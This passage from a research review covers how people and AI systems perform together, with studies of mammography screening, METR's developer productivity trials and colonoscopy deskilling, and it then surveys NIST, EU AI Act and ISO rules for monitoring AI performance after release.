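Pairs in the newer studies did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over the person alone, though they had made no significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

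Conversation may help too. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the *ChatBench* data and estimated that chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. Chatting with Llama raised it by 16 points, although Llama scored only 39% alone, compared with 55.5% for people. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve, which they could not have done by copying its answers. In the experiment with one-way advice, people gained only where the AI was right. The two experiments differed in their tasks, models and participants, so conversation may not fully explain the different results.

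Their finding that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone calls for caution, because a format that limits the AI makes complementarity easier to find. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone beat people with GPT-4o on the mathematics questions when the model could write freely. The two papers also give different gaps between the models' solo scores, 32 points and 25, so they must have calculated those scores differently.

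### A trial in breast screening

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or online. The largest completed field trial discussed here is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

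*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more, but it did not show that the AI lowered the rate.

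Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. The trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers found with the AI may be overdiagnosed.

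MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation because it involved real patients and measured an outcome that took years to collect. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show complementarity. It also tested one division of labour, in which the software's scores determined how many radiologists read each scan. A hospital that showed the same scores to two radiologists for every scan could not expect the same reduction in radiologists' workload.

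The result also comes from only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore read more of those cancers. This may improve screening, but nobody has repeated the trial to check. A British trial with 700,000 women is now testing whether AI can replace the second reader, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

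### Proposed ways of measuring a pair

Accuracy alone can't show why a person and an AI system succeed or fail together. Three proposals add other measures, but some have had much more testing with people than others.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Workload, awareness of the situation, trust, understanding of the AI, teamwork and results | Extensive for workload and awareness, less settled for the rest |
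| Kulveit and colleagues | Results, effects on the person and how smoothly the two work together | None of the scheme as a whole |
| Li and Nakahara | Complementarity, human effort, reliance, retained knowledge and the person's sense of control | None |

A National Academies report for the US Air Force drew on decades of research into automation. Researchers had developed many competing ways to measure trust, or people's understanding of an AI system, but had not established which were reliable. The report called for a common set of measures so that studies could be compared. It also recommended tests with people before any software update that affects how they use the system, and more testing when working conditions change. In one study it cites to show why teamwork matters, an AI teammate volunteered less information than a human one would, and over time its human teammates volunteered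 less too.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that benchmarks steer research. If developers compete to beat people at a task, they will build systems that replace people, and nobody will reward a system for asking good questions or helping its user learn. They propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. Test the AI alone, which is fast and cheap, to screen for basic ability.
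2. Test it with simulated people, to improve the design of the collaboration.
3. Test it with real people before release in settings where the result matters.

The paper proposes choosing measures to suit the work. For a system that advises a nurse, evaluators would measure how well she chooses when to override it. For one that acts while she supervises, they would measure how many errors she catches and how long she can stay attentive. The paper suggests a first benchmark in which programmers would try to fix real software faults with and without an AI, and the AI would also try alone, which would allow all three comparisons. The paper reports no experiment, and its claim about incentives is plausible but untested.

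Li and Nakahara calculate four of their five measures from records of what the person and the AI did. In their test, an AI agent proposed charts of factory data and a simulated analyst accepted, changed or rejected them. The measures correctly reflected the habits built into the analyst. As Li and Nakahara made the analyst more willing to accept proposals, measured over-reliance rose from 0 to 1 and under-reliance fell from 1 to 0. The number of corrections needed to reach a set standard fell from 2.18 to 0.70 over five sessions when the agent kept the analyst's earlier corrections, but did not fall when the agent didn't keep them.

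The simulated pair did better than either member alone in 34.7% of the settings, all of which had an analyst who knew little. Changing how much the score rewarded readable charts raised the figure to 67%. Whether a pair counts as complementary can therefore depend on how evaluators weigh one quality against another, and they should fix the weights before they see the results.

The reliance rates seem the most useful of these measures for a hospital, since they show whether the nurse needs help trusting good advice or rejecting bad advice. A questionnaire about trust can't replace them, because a nurse may say she distrusts the AI and still accept most of its mistakes.

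### The cost of joint tests

Joint tests take far more work than running a model on stored examples. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between the nurse's 75% and the pair's 80%, the hospital would need about 1,100 decisions with the AI and as many without it. At two minutes each, these would take 73 hours of nurses' time. The hospital would need more decisions if only a few nurses made them all, because each nurse's habits would then have a large effect on the result. The supplier might also release a new version before the hospital finished.

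The cost of these studies varies a great deal. *ChatBench* paid its participants $5 each plus ten cents per correct answer, so basic pay for 650 people came to $3,250. Online workers are cheaper than nurses, but using them as substitutes may give misleading results. In *AutoAnalysis*, online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

Simulated users are even cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained a language model on their records to imitate users, which improved the correlation between its predictions and the accuracy that real users and AI achieved together by 22 to 26 points on new questions. Kulveit and colleagues caution that simulated users probably show less bias, fatigue and variety than real ones, and would use them only for early screening.

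*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 data analysis sessions in which an AI agent worked alone or with simulated colleagues. Using people instead would have been very expensive. Scores were 0.71 out of 1 for the agent alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one simulated colleague, and 0.63 with two. Agreeing in advance who knew what and who had to approve which steps raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. But the simulated colleagues ran on the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, and probably shared most of its blind spots. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coordination than about what a human expert would add.

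Joint results depend on which users are tested. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at the task, with at least 38% of the variation in the former not predictable from how well people did alone. A hospital that tested only its most enthusiastic nurses could get a result that did not apply to the rest. Users may also change as they learn the AI's weaknesses or lose skills of their own. Testing the AI without users does not solve this problem, because it leaves out the variation that will affect patients. It is better to test a representative group of users and report the spread of results as well as the average.

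### When testing the AI alone is enough

Some systems act without a person checking each decision. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and gave its result without a specialist reviewing the images. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Its own accuracy determined who received a positive result, but not whether patients then went for treatment.

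Driving is a more complicated case. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a self-driving car needs rigorous testing on its own, but point out that other drivers share the road and that in some cars a person must take over when the system reaches its limits. Testing the car by itself can't show how quickly that person will react.

Standalone tests are also necessary for judging a pair, because establishing complementarity requires knowing how well the AI does alone. A low standalone score is a less reliable reason to reject a model before any joint test. Llama, for example, did worse alone than people did, yet still appeared to help them.

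The invented hospital might need both kinds of test for the same score. If an alarm automatically ordered a blood test, the score's own sensitivity and specificity would determine who got one. If a nurse then read the result and decided whether to call a doctor, the hospital would have to test that decision with nurses.

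## How joint human-AI results change over time

A nurse making 100 yes-or-no decisions gets 75 right alone and 80 with the AI. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% over a year, but she still accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

| | AI 80% accurate | AI 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, nurse accepts | 72 | 54 |
| AI right, nurse rejects | 8 | 6 |
| AI wrong, nurse accepts | 12 | 24 |
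| AI wrong, nurse rejects | 8 | 16 |
| Right decisions by the pair | 80 | 70 |

The pair now gets 70 right, five fewer than the nurse would alone. The AI used to improve her results and now worsens them, though her habits haven't changed. To get back to 75, she would have to accept fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers instead of 60%.

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is misleading here. She accepts 84 of the AI's 100 answers at first and 78 a year later. The number falls only because more of the answers are wrong. A manager who tracked acceptance might think she had noticed the AI getting worse and become more careful.

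### Changes on the human side

In practice her habits would probably change too. Five kinds of change are worth separating, because they call for different responses.

| Change | How it shows in the data | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use the tool | She rejects more wrong answers and still accepts the right ones | A better AI, if nobody tests the AI alone |
| Novelty wearing off | An early gain shrinks, then levels off | A decline in the AI |
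| Growing trust | She accepts more answers, right and wrong alike | Learning, because she also works faster and accepts more right answers |
| Loss of unaided skill | Her score without the AI falls | Growing trust, because she also catches fewer mistakes |
| Different tasks | Averages change, but results on any one kind of task do not | Any of the others |

Growing trust can leave the joint result unchanged for years. Suppose the nurse comes to accept 95% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. While the AI is 80% accurate, the pair still gets 76 + 4 = 80 of every 100 cases right. If the AI's accuracy then drifts down to 60%, the pair gets 57 + 8 = 65 right, instead of the 70 it would have got before her trust grew. A hospital could anticipate this only by recording how often she accepts wrong answers.

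Loss of skill can make the AI look more useful. If the nurse's unaided score falls from 75 correct decisions to 65 while the nurse and AI together still get 80, the AI's apparent benefit grows from five decisions to 15. Patients' care has not improved, and it is worse whenever the AI is unavailable.

A change in the tasks people handle is the hardest to spot in a summary figure. If the AI starts to handle the easy cases by itself, a nurse's average accuracy falls because only hard cases reach her. Comparing her accuracy on the same kind of case before and after the change would show that she is as good as before.

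### METR's developer trials

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the first trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers first listed real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Listing the tasks first mattered because developers with AI may write longer code or split a job into more pieces, which makes their output look larger than it is.

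The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

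The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so some of the slowdown may have come from learning it. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on nine. They warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

The result of a single trial of this size is uncertain. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that repeat trials might find tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if AI did not improve. This assumes their results would vary as much as those of trials in medicine and economics.

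METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time was −18% (range −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and −4% (range −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers, and both ranges include zero.

The returning developers seem to have gone from slower to faster. Better models are the most obvious of three changes that could explain this. The developers had also had months to learn the tools, and six of the original 16 are missing from the comparison. The trials can't separate these causes, and METR itself called its new data unreliable.

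### Why the second trial probably understates the gain

By late 2025, a growing share of developers declined to take part in METR's study because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

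A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a developer might have 20 tasks, of which ten take two hours each with or without AI, and ten take four hours each without it and two with it. Across all 20, AI reduces the total from 60 hours to 40, a cut of 33%. If the developer withholds five of the tasks that benefit, AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 30, a cut of 25%. If the developer withholds all ten, the measured benefit is zero.

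Another problem probably biased the results in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the recorded times without AI were too short. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which could have biased the results in either direction.

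The argument about direction is weaker because it relies on developers' expectations. Developers held back the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the first trial had shown how inaccurate their expectations could be. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked this with the published data. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of an hour or more, and 5% on the rest. This suggests their expectations had some predictive value, although TFD had chosen the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference.

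TFD also tried a rough correction. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those that gained most in the data, the overall saving would be about 20% instead of 6%. But the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. If developers don't submit such tasks, a correction based on the submitted ones can't account for that tenfold difference.

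METR is probably right that its estimates are a lower bound, but it is hard to tell from the data how much higher the true values are.

### What METR tried next

METR listed several ways to replace the design. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade people to accept working without AI. Assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing tasks according to the coin flip, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the comparison would need more people. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of task. Surveys and records of ordinary work don't require a group that works without AI.

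METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the extra value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the smallest estimates of any group. The researchers could examine public work in two of the seven most extreme cases, and they were confident that both people had overstated the gain.

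The gap between speed and value exists partly because people change which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher spends her 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, she spends two hours building a dashboard that would have taken 40 by hand, and the other 38 on experiments at her old speed. Her week's output would have taken 78 hours without AI, so she appears almost twice as fast. But she is no faster at experiments, and without AI she would never have spent a week on the dashboard. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* therefore distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

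Epoch AI had the same problem when it used language models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

Access to a company's internal records doesn't replace a comparison group either. METR examined evidence from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't evaluate it themselves.

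The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. All participants had AI and none chose the task, which removes the two main problems of the second trial. But the pilot tested only one task, and the figure describes the gain over an older model rather than over no AI.

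### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

The developer trials measured how fast people worked but did not test whether they had lost any skill. The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer.

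*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

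Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, though these were rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than the doctors' own rate before the AI arrived. An evaluator who compared only days with and without the AI would conclude that it raised detection by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit, if working with it had already made the doctors in the control group less attentive.

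Critics have offered other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to shorten their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Sánchez adds that the season may have played a part.

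Chance may explain some of the variation in how far rates fell within the study. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Groups that have had unusually good months tend to look worse in the next ones, whatever happens in between. That can't easily account for the fall in the overall rate, but it is a reason not to read much into the differences between groups.

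*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study designed to test for these effects. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

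| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The range for the experienced group is consistent with a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

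Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors wait for its prompts, that habit may fade once the prompts stop. This would fit Osmani's doubt that doctors had truly lost skill.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, complicates that explanation. It covers a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so examinations with and without AI took place over the same period, as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

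Doctors in both follow-ups gained experience over the years, which can hide a decline caused by AI. The short Polish study largely avoided this problem. By the last phase, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had on average 17 more months of practice than in the first. If practice had raised their rate by five points and AI had lowered it by five, the study would have found no change. AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with AI later did better on quality measures, though they studied only six doctors.

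In a published exchange with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, the Polish researchers call their own study hypothesis-generating, which is fair. Attention could plausibly change quickly when AI is switched on and off, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak.

### A rate of cognitive drift

A hospital that wanted to watch for such a loss would need a number to track. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose the human cognitive drift rate:

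HCDR = [Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁),

where Q(t) is a person's score at time t in a test with the AI switched off. If the nurse scores 75 in January and 72 in July, her rate is −3/6, or half a point a month. A rate of zero or more counts as amplification, meaning that the AI adds to her abilities. A negative rate counts as delegation, meaning that she is handing them over. Di Santi and Florida would have designers seek the best joint performance that keeps the rate at zero or above.

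Testing people without the AI at regular intervals is sound, but the sign of the rate is a poor test of whether their skill is falling. If the nurse answers 100 questions each time, chance alone can move the difference between her scores by about 12 points either way. If her skill has not changed, the measured rate will still be negative about half the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75 to 72, she would need to answer about 3,400 questions each time, which would take 113 hours at two minutes per question.

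Applied to the colonoscopy results, the rule would class the experienced Norwegian doctors' change as delegation, although their results fell by only 1.1 points in just under ten months (−0.1 points a month), which is well within chance. It would class their inexperienced colleagues as amplified, although 17 months of practice might explain their gain. The Polish doctors' results fell by about 2 points a month. If that continued, they would find no adenomas within a year, so a rate measured over a few months is a poor guide to the long run.

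Van de Sande and colleagues raise a different objection to treating every decline as a failure. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as inspecting folds of the bowel that the camera has not yet shown. Van de Sande and colleagues regard this as safe if staff keep enough skill to cope when the AI is absent or wrong. On that view, a hospital should set a minimum score for its nurses working without the AI and act when their scores approach it. A slow decline would not matter while scores were still well above the minimum.

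Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation, in which they set how quickly unaided skill declined. The simulation shows that the formulas can distinguish the programmed cases, but it doesn't show that real people behave like them. Their dependency ratio, one of the companion measures, is also misleading for the drifting AI. It divides the AI's accuracy by the pair's, so it falls from 80/80 = 1 to 60/70 = 0.86 as the AI gets worse. This makes the nurse seem less dependent on the AI, although she accepts its answers exactly as before.

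### What to compare with when nobody works without AI

A trial without AI becomes harder to run as people get used to having it, because working by hand takes increasingly longer than working with AI. In some jobs, there may soon be nobody who still works without it. Evaluators can use several other methods instead, but each covers a narrower question.

**Periodic unaided tests** show how staff would perform if the system failed. The invented hospital could give its nurses stored cases with known answers, which puts no patient at risk. If ten nurses each assessed 100 cases, the hospital could measure a change in the group's average score to within about four points. The nurses would know they were being tested, so they might try harder than on a night shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording results with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling periods of practice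 with the AI off.

These tests cannot show whether introducing the AI was a good idea, because a nurse who has used it for three years and loses it for a day is not the same as a nurse who never had it. The hospital can answer that question only if it measured its nurses' performance before introducing the AI.

Comparing people who use a new version with people who use an older one shows whether an upgrade is worthwhile, which is often the decision facing an organisation that will never return to working by hand. In principle, the results of successive comparisons can be multiplied to estimate the total gain over working without AI. If the first version made people 1.2 times as fast as no AI, and the next made them 1.8 times as fast as the first, the total gain would be 1.2 × 1.8, or about 2.2 times. This assumes that somebody measured the first gain and that both comparisons used the same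 kind of task and similar people. An error in either comparison carries through to the total. If both groups have lost some skill, comparing them will not reveal it.

Facchini's audit of hosted models showed that old versions also disappear, so an organisation that wants a fixed baseline has to keep a model it can run itself.

**A fixed set of tasks** avoids the need for an old version. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI. New people would do the tasks with each new model, at roughly $10,000 a round. This would make it easy to track progress from one model to the next. But the estimates of unaided time never change, so if they are twice the true figures, every speed-up will look twice as large as it is. The tasks may also end up in the training data of later models.

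**Staggered access** gives people a new version at different times, in random order, much as a hospital might introduce a system to its wards in stages. Those who are waiting keep their current tools, which is much easier to accept than giving up AI. But comparing them with those who have the new version mostly captures its effects in the first months, when people are still learning and the novelty has not worn off. The comparison also fails if those who are waiting buy the new version themselves.

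An employer could also pay people to stop using AI. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access for that month, and METR suggests that a future survey actually take the tools away from some respondents. This would restore a true comparison with work done without AI. But people who gain least from the tools would accept the offer most readily, so unless the payment is high enough for nearly everyone to accept, the result would understate the benefit in the same way as METR's second trial.

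## Existing rules and standards for monitoring after release

A hospital that monitors its risk score has to decide which patients to count, how often to count them and how large a decline in performance to tolerate. If every hospital decides differently, nobody can compare the results. Laws and standards could settle these questions, but most only require someone to monitor the system and let that person decide how.

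### Four kinds of rule

A law binds the people it covers, and an authority can penalise them for breaking it. Guidance explains how a regulator expects people to comply with the law. It is not usually binding, but a company that ignores it may have to show that its own approach works equally well. A management standard requires an organisation to have a process, such as a written plan and a person in charge of it. A measurement standard specifies how to measure something. Private bodies write most standards, and following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

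| Kind of rule | What it might require for the invented risk score |
|---|---|
| Law | The supplier collects data on how well the score performs in use |
| Guidance | The supplier's plan names its metrics and says how often it will check them |
| Management standard | The hospital appoints someone to review the results and record what they decide |
| Measurement standard | Staff check a random sample of 1,000 patients, count an infection only if a laboratory culture confirms it within three days, and report sensitivity with its margin of error |

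Of the four, only the measurement standard would make two hospitals' figures comparable. A hospital could follow the other three and still report a sensitivity of either 80% or 87.5% for the same score, depending on whether it counted the mildest cases as infections.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report for NIST (NIST AI 800-4) records what people who monitor AI systems find difficult. It sets no requirements. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 staff of federal agencies at one, 26 invited experts from outside government at another, and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium at the third. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through their references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the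 workshop remarks and passages from the papers into six categories.

| Category | What people monitor | Example from the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The score's sensitivity |
| Operations | Whether the service runs reliably | Hours when the laboratory feed was down |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How often nurses dismiss a correct alarm |
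| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to tamper with the score's inputs |
| Compliance | Whether the system and its users follow the rules | Use of the score to send patients home without approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of patients benefit less than others |

The most important complaint here is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do when a monitor detected something odd. They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the findings, describes the monitoring of AI systems as "vast and fragmented".

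Rao and colleagues give several reasons why the gap is hard to close. Teams define their metrics separately for each use, which makes common tools difficult to build. Logs may contain private data that companies can't lawfully share. They also cite another paper's warning that a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year. Differences between uses are a good reason to avoid setting one threshold for every AI system, but a much weaker reason to avoid agreeing on how to estimate sensitivity, since the arithmetic is the same for infections and loan defaults.

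Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller one. The report lists six gaps and barriers under human factors, more than in any other category, and only one under security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, given how few studies have tested people and AI together in real use. However, the two shares are not strictly comparable, because the team counted individual remarks for the workshops and papers with at least one relevant passage for the literature.

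Participants also described obstacles to studying users. Pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people, and one participant said an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

NIST has also worked on a possible remedy, publishing an outline in July 2025 for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. NIST planned to develop the outline into a draft and offer it to private standards bodies. The outline described a general framework, so a hospital would still have needed a more specific document to determine how many patients to check.

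Rao and colleagues cite White House memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to monitor their own AI continuously. It applies only to those agencies, so it would not affect a private hospital or its supplier.

### The European Union's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act (2024) imposes the broadest legal duty to monitor AI after release. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The hospital in the example would be a deployer, so it would have to monitor the score according to the supplier's instructions and pass on relevant information.

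Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. Providers choose their own metrics and must declare them along with the system's accuracy. In the invented example, the supplier of the score could declare an overall accuracy of 89%. When the new strain arrived, accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, although the score would miss 300 infections a year instead of 200.

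Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. It does not cover a fixed score whose alarms lead staff to prevent infections, even though this prevention distorts the score's measured sensitivity.

The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler regime, which *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes as a flexible framework in place of a harmonised plan. The resulting amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation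 Timeline*. A template would have made providers' plans easier to compare, though it might not have prescribed any statistical method.

The amendment also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

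The guidance is therefore due only three months before the first of these dates. A supplier that waited for it would have little time to arrange data collection with its hospitals.

The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists Article 72, and Article 73's duty to report serious incidents, as applicable from 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. Future of Privacy Forum explains that the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Article 72 is in another chapter, so both accounts may be right. Providers would then have to check for continued compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the duty probably has little practical force until those requirements take effect.

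The Commission has not finished its guidance on incidents either. It consulted on a draft in September 2025, after its August deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum reported after the amendment was published that no final version had appeared.

### European and international standards

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission first wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Those became the actual dates, so the rules can take effect even if the standards are not ready.

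The European Commission's request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC placed monitoring after release under quality management. A draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. The monitoring requirement will therefore probably be a management process. Any common method for calculating performance would more naturally belong in the separate work on accuracy, which hospitals and suppliers need most if they want comparable results.

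ISO and IEC published their management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must decide what to monitor, how and when, and must then evaluate the results. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The invented hospital could satisfy this part of the standard if it planned to count only its alarms and counted them as planned, yet still miss the new strain, because the strain doesn't change the number of alarms.

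ISO and IEC also have documents that deal more directly with measurement. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, defines metrics such as accuracy, precision and sensitivity for assessing models that sort cases into classes. Two hospitals that followed it could use the same formula for sensitivity, but they would still have to agree on what counts as an infection and how to find the patients for whom no alarm sounded. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing of AI systems and builds on general software testing standards. Neither sets an acceptable level of performance for a particular use.

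Following an ISO standard does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act. Rao and colleagues quote a researcher who assessed ISO standards and found that they differ from the Act on what counts as an AI system.

Medical devices have a longer history of monitoring. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on their products and to report any statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents. Manufacturers choose the method for determining significance.

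That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose every infection that the invented score misses counted as such an incident, so that the new strain raised the average from 3.8 a week to 5.8. Two suppliers could both say they had followed the rule but get very different results. One that tested each week separately, with a false alarm rate of about 4%, would get a significant result in only about one week in four. One that compared whole years would almost certainly detect the increase, but might do so many months late.

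### Medical devices in the United States

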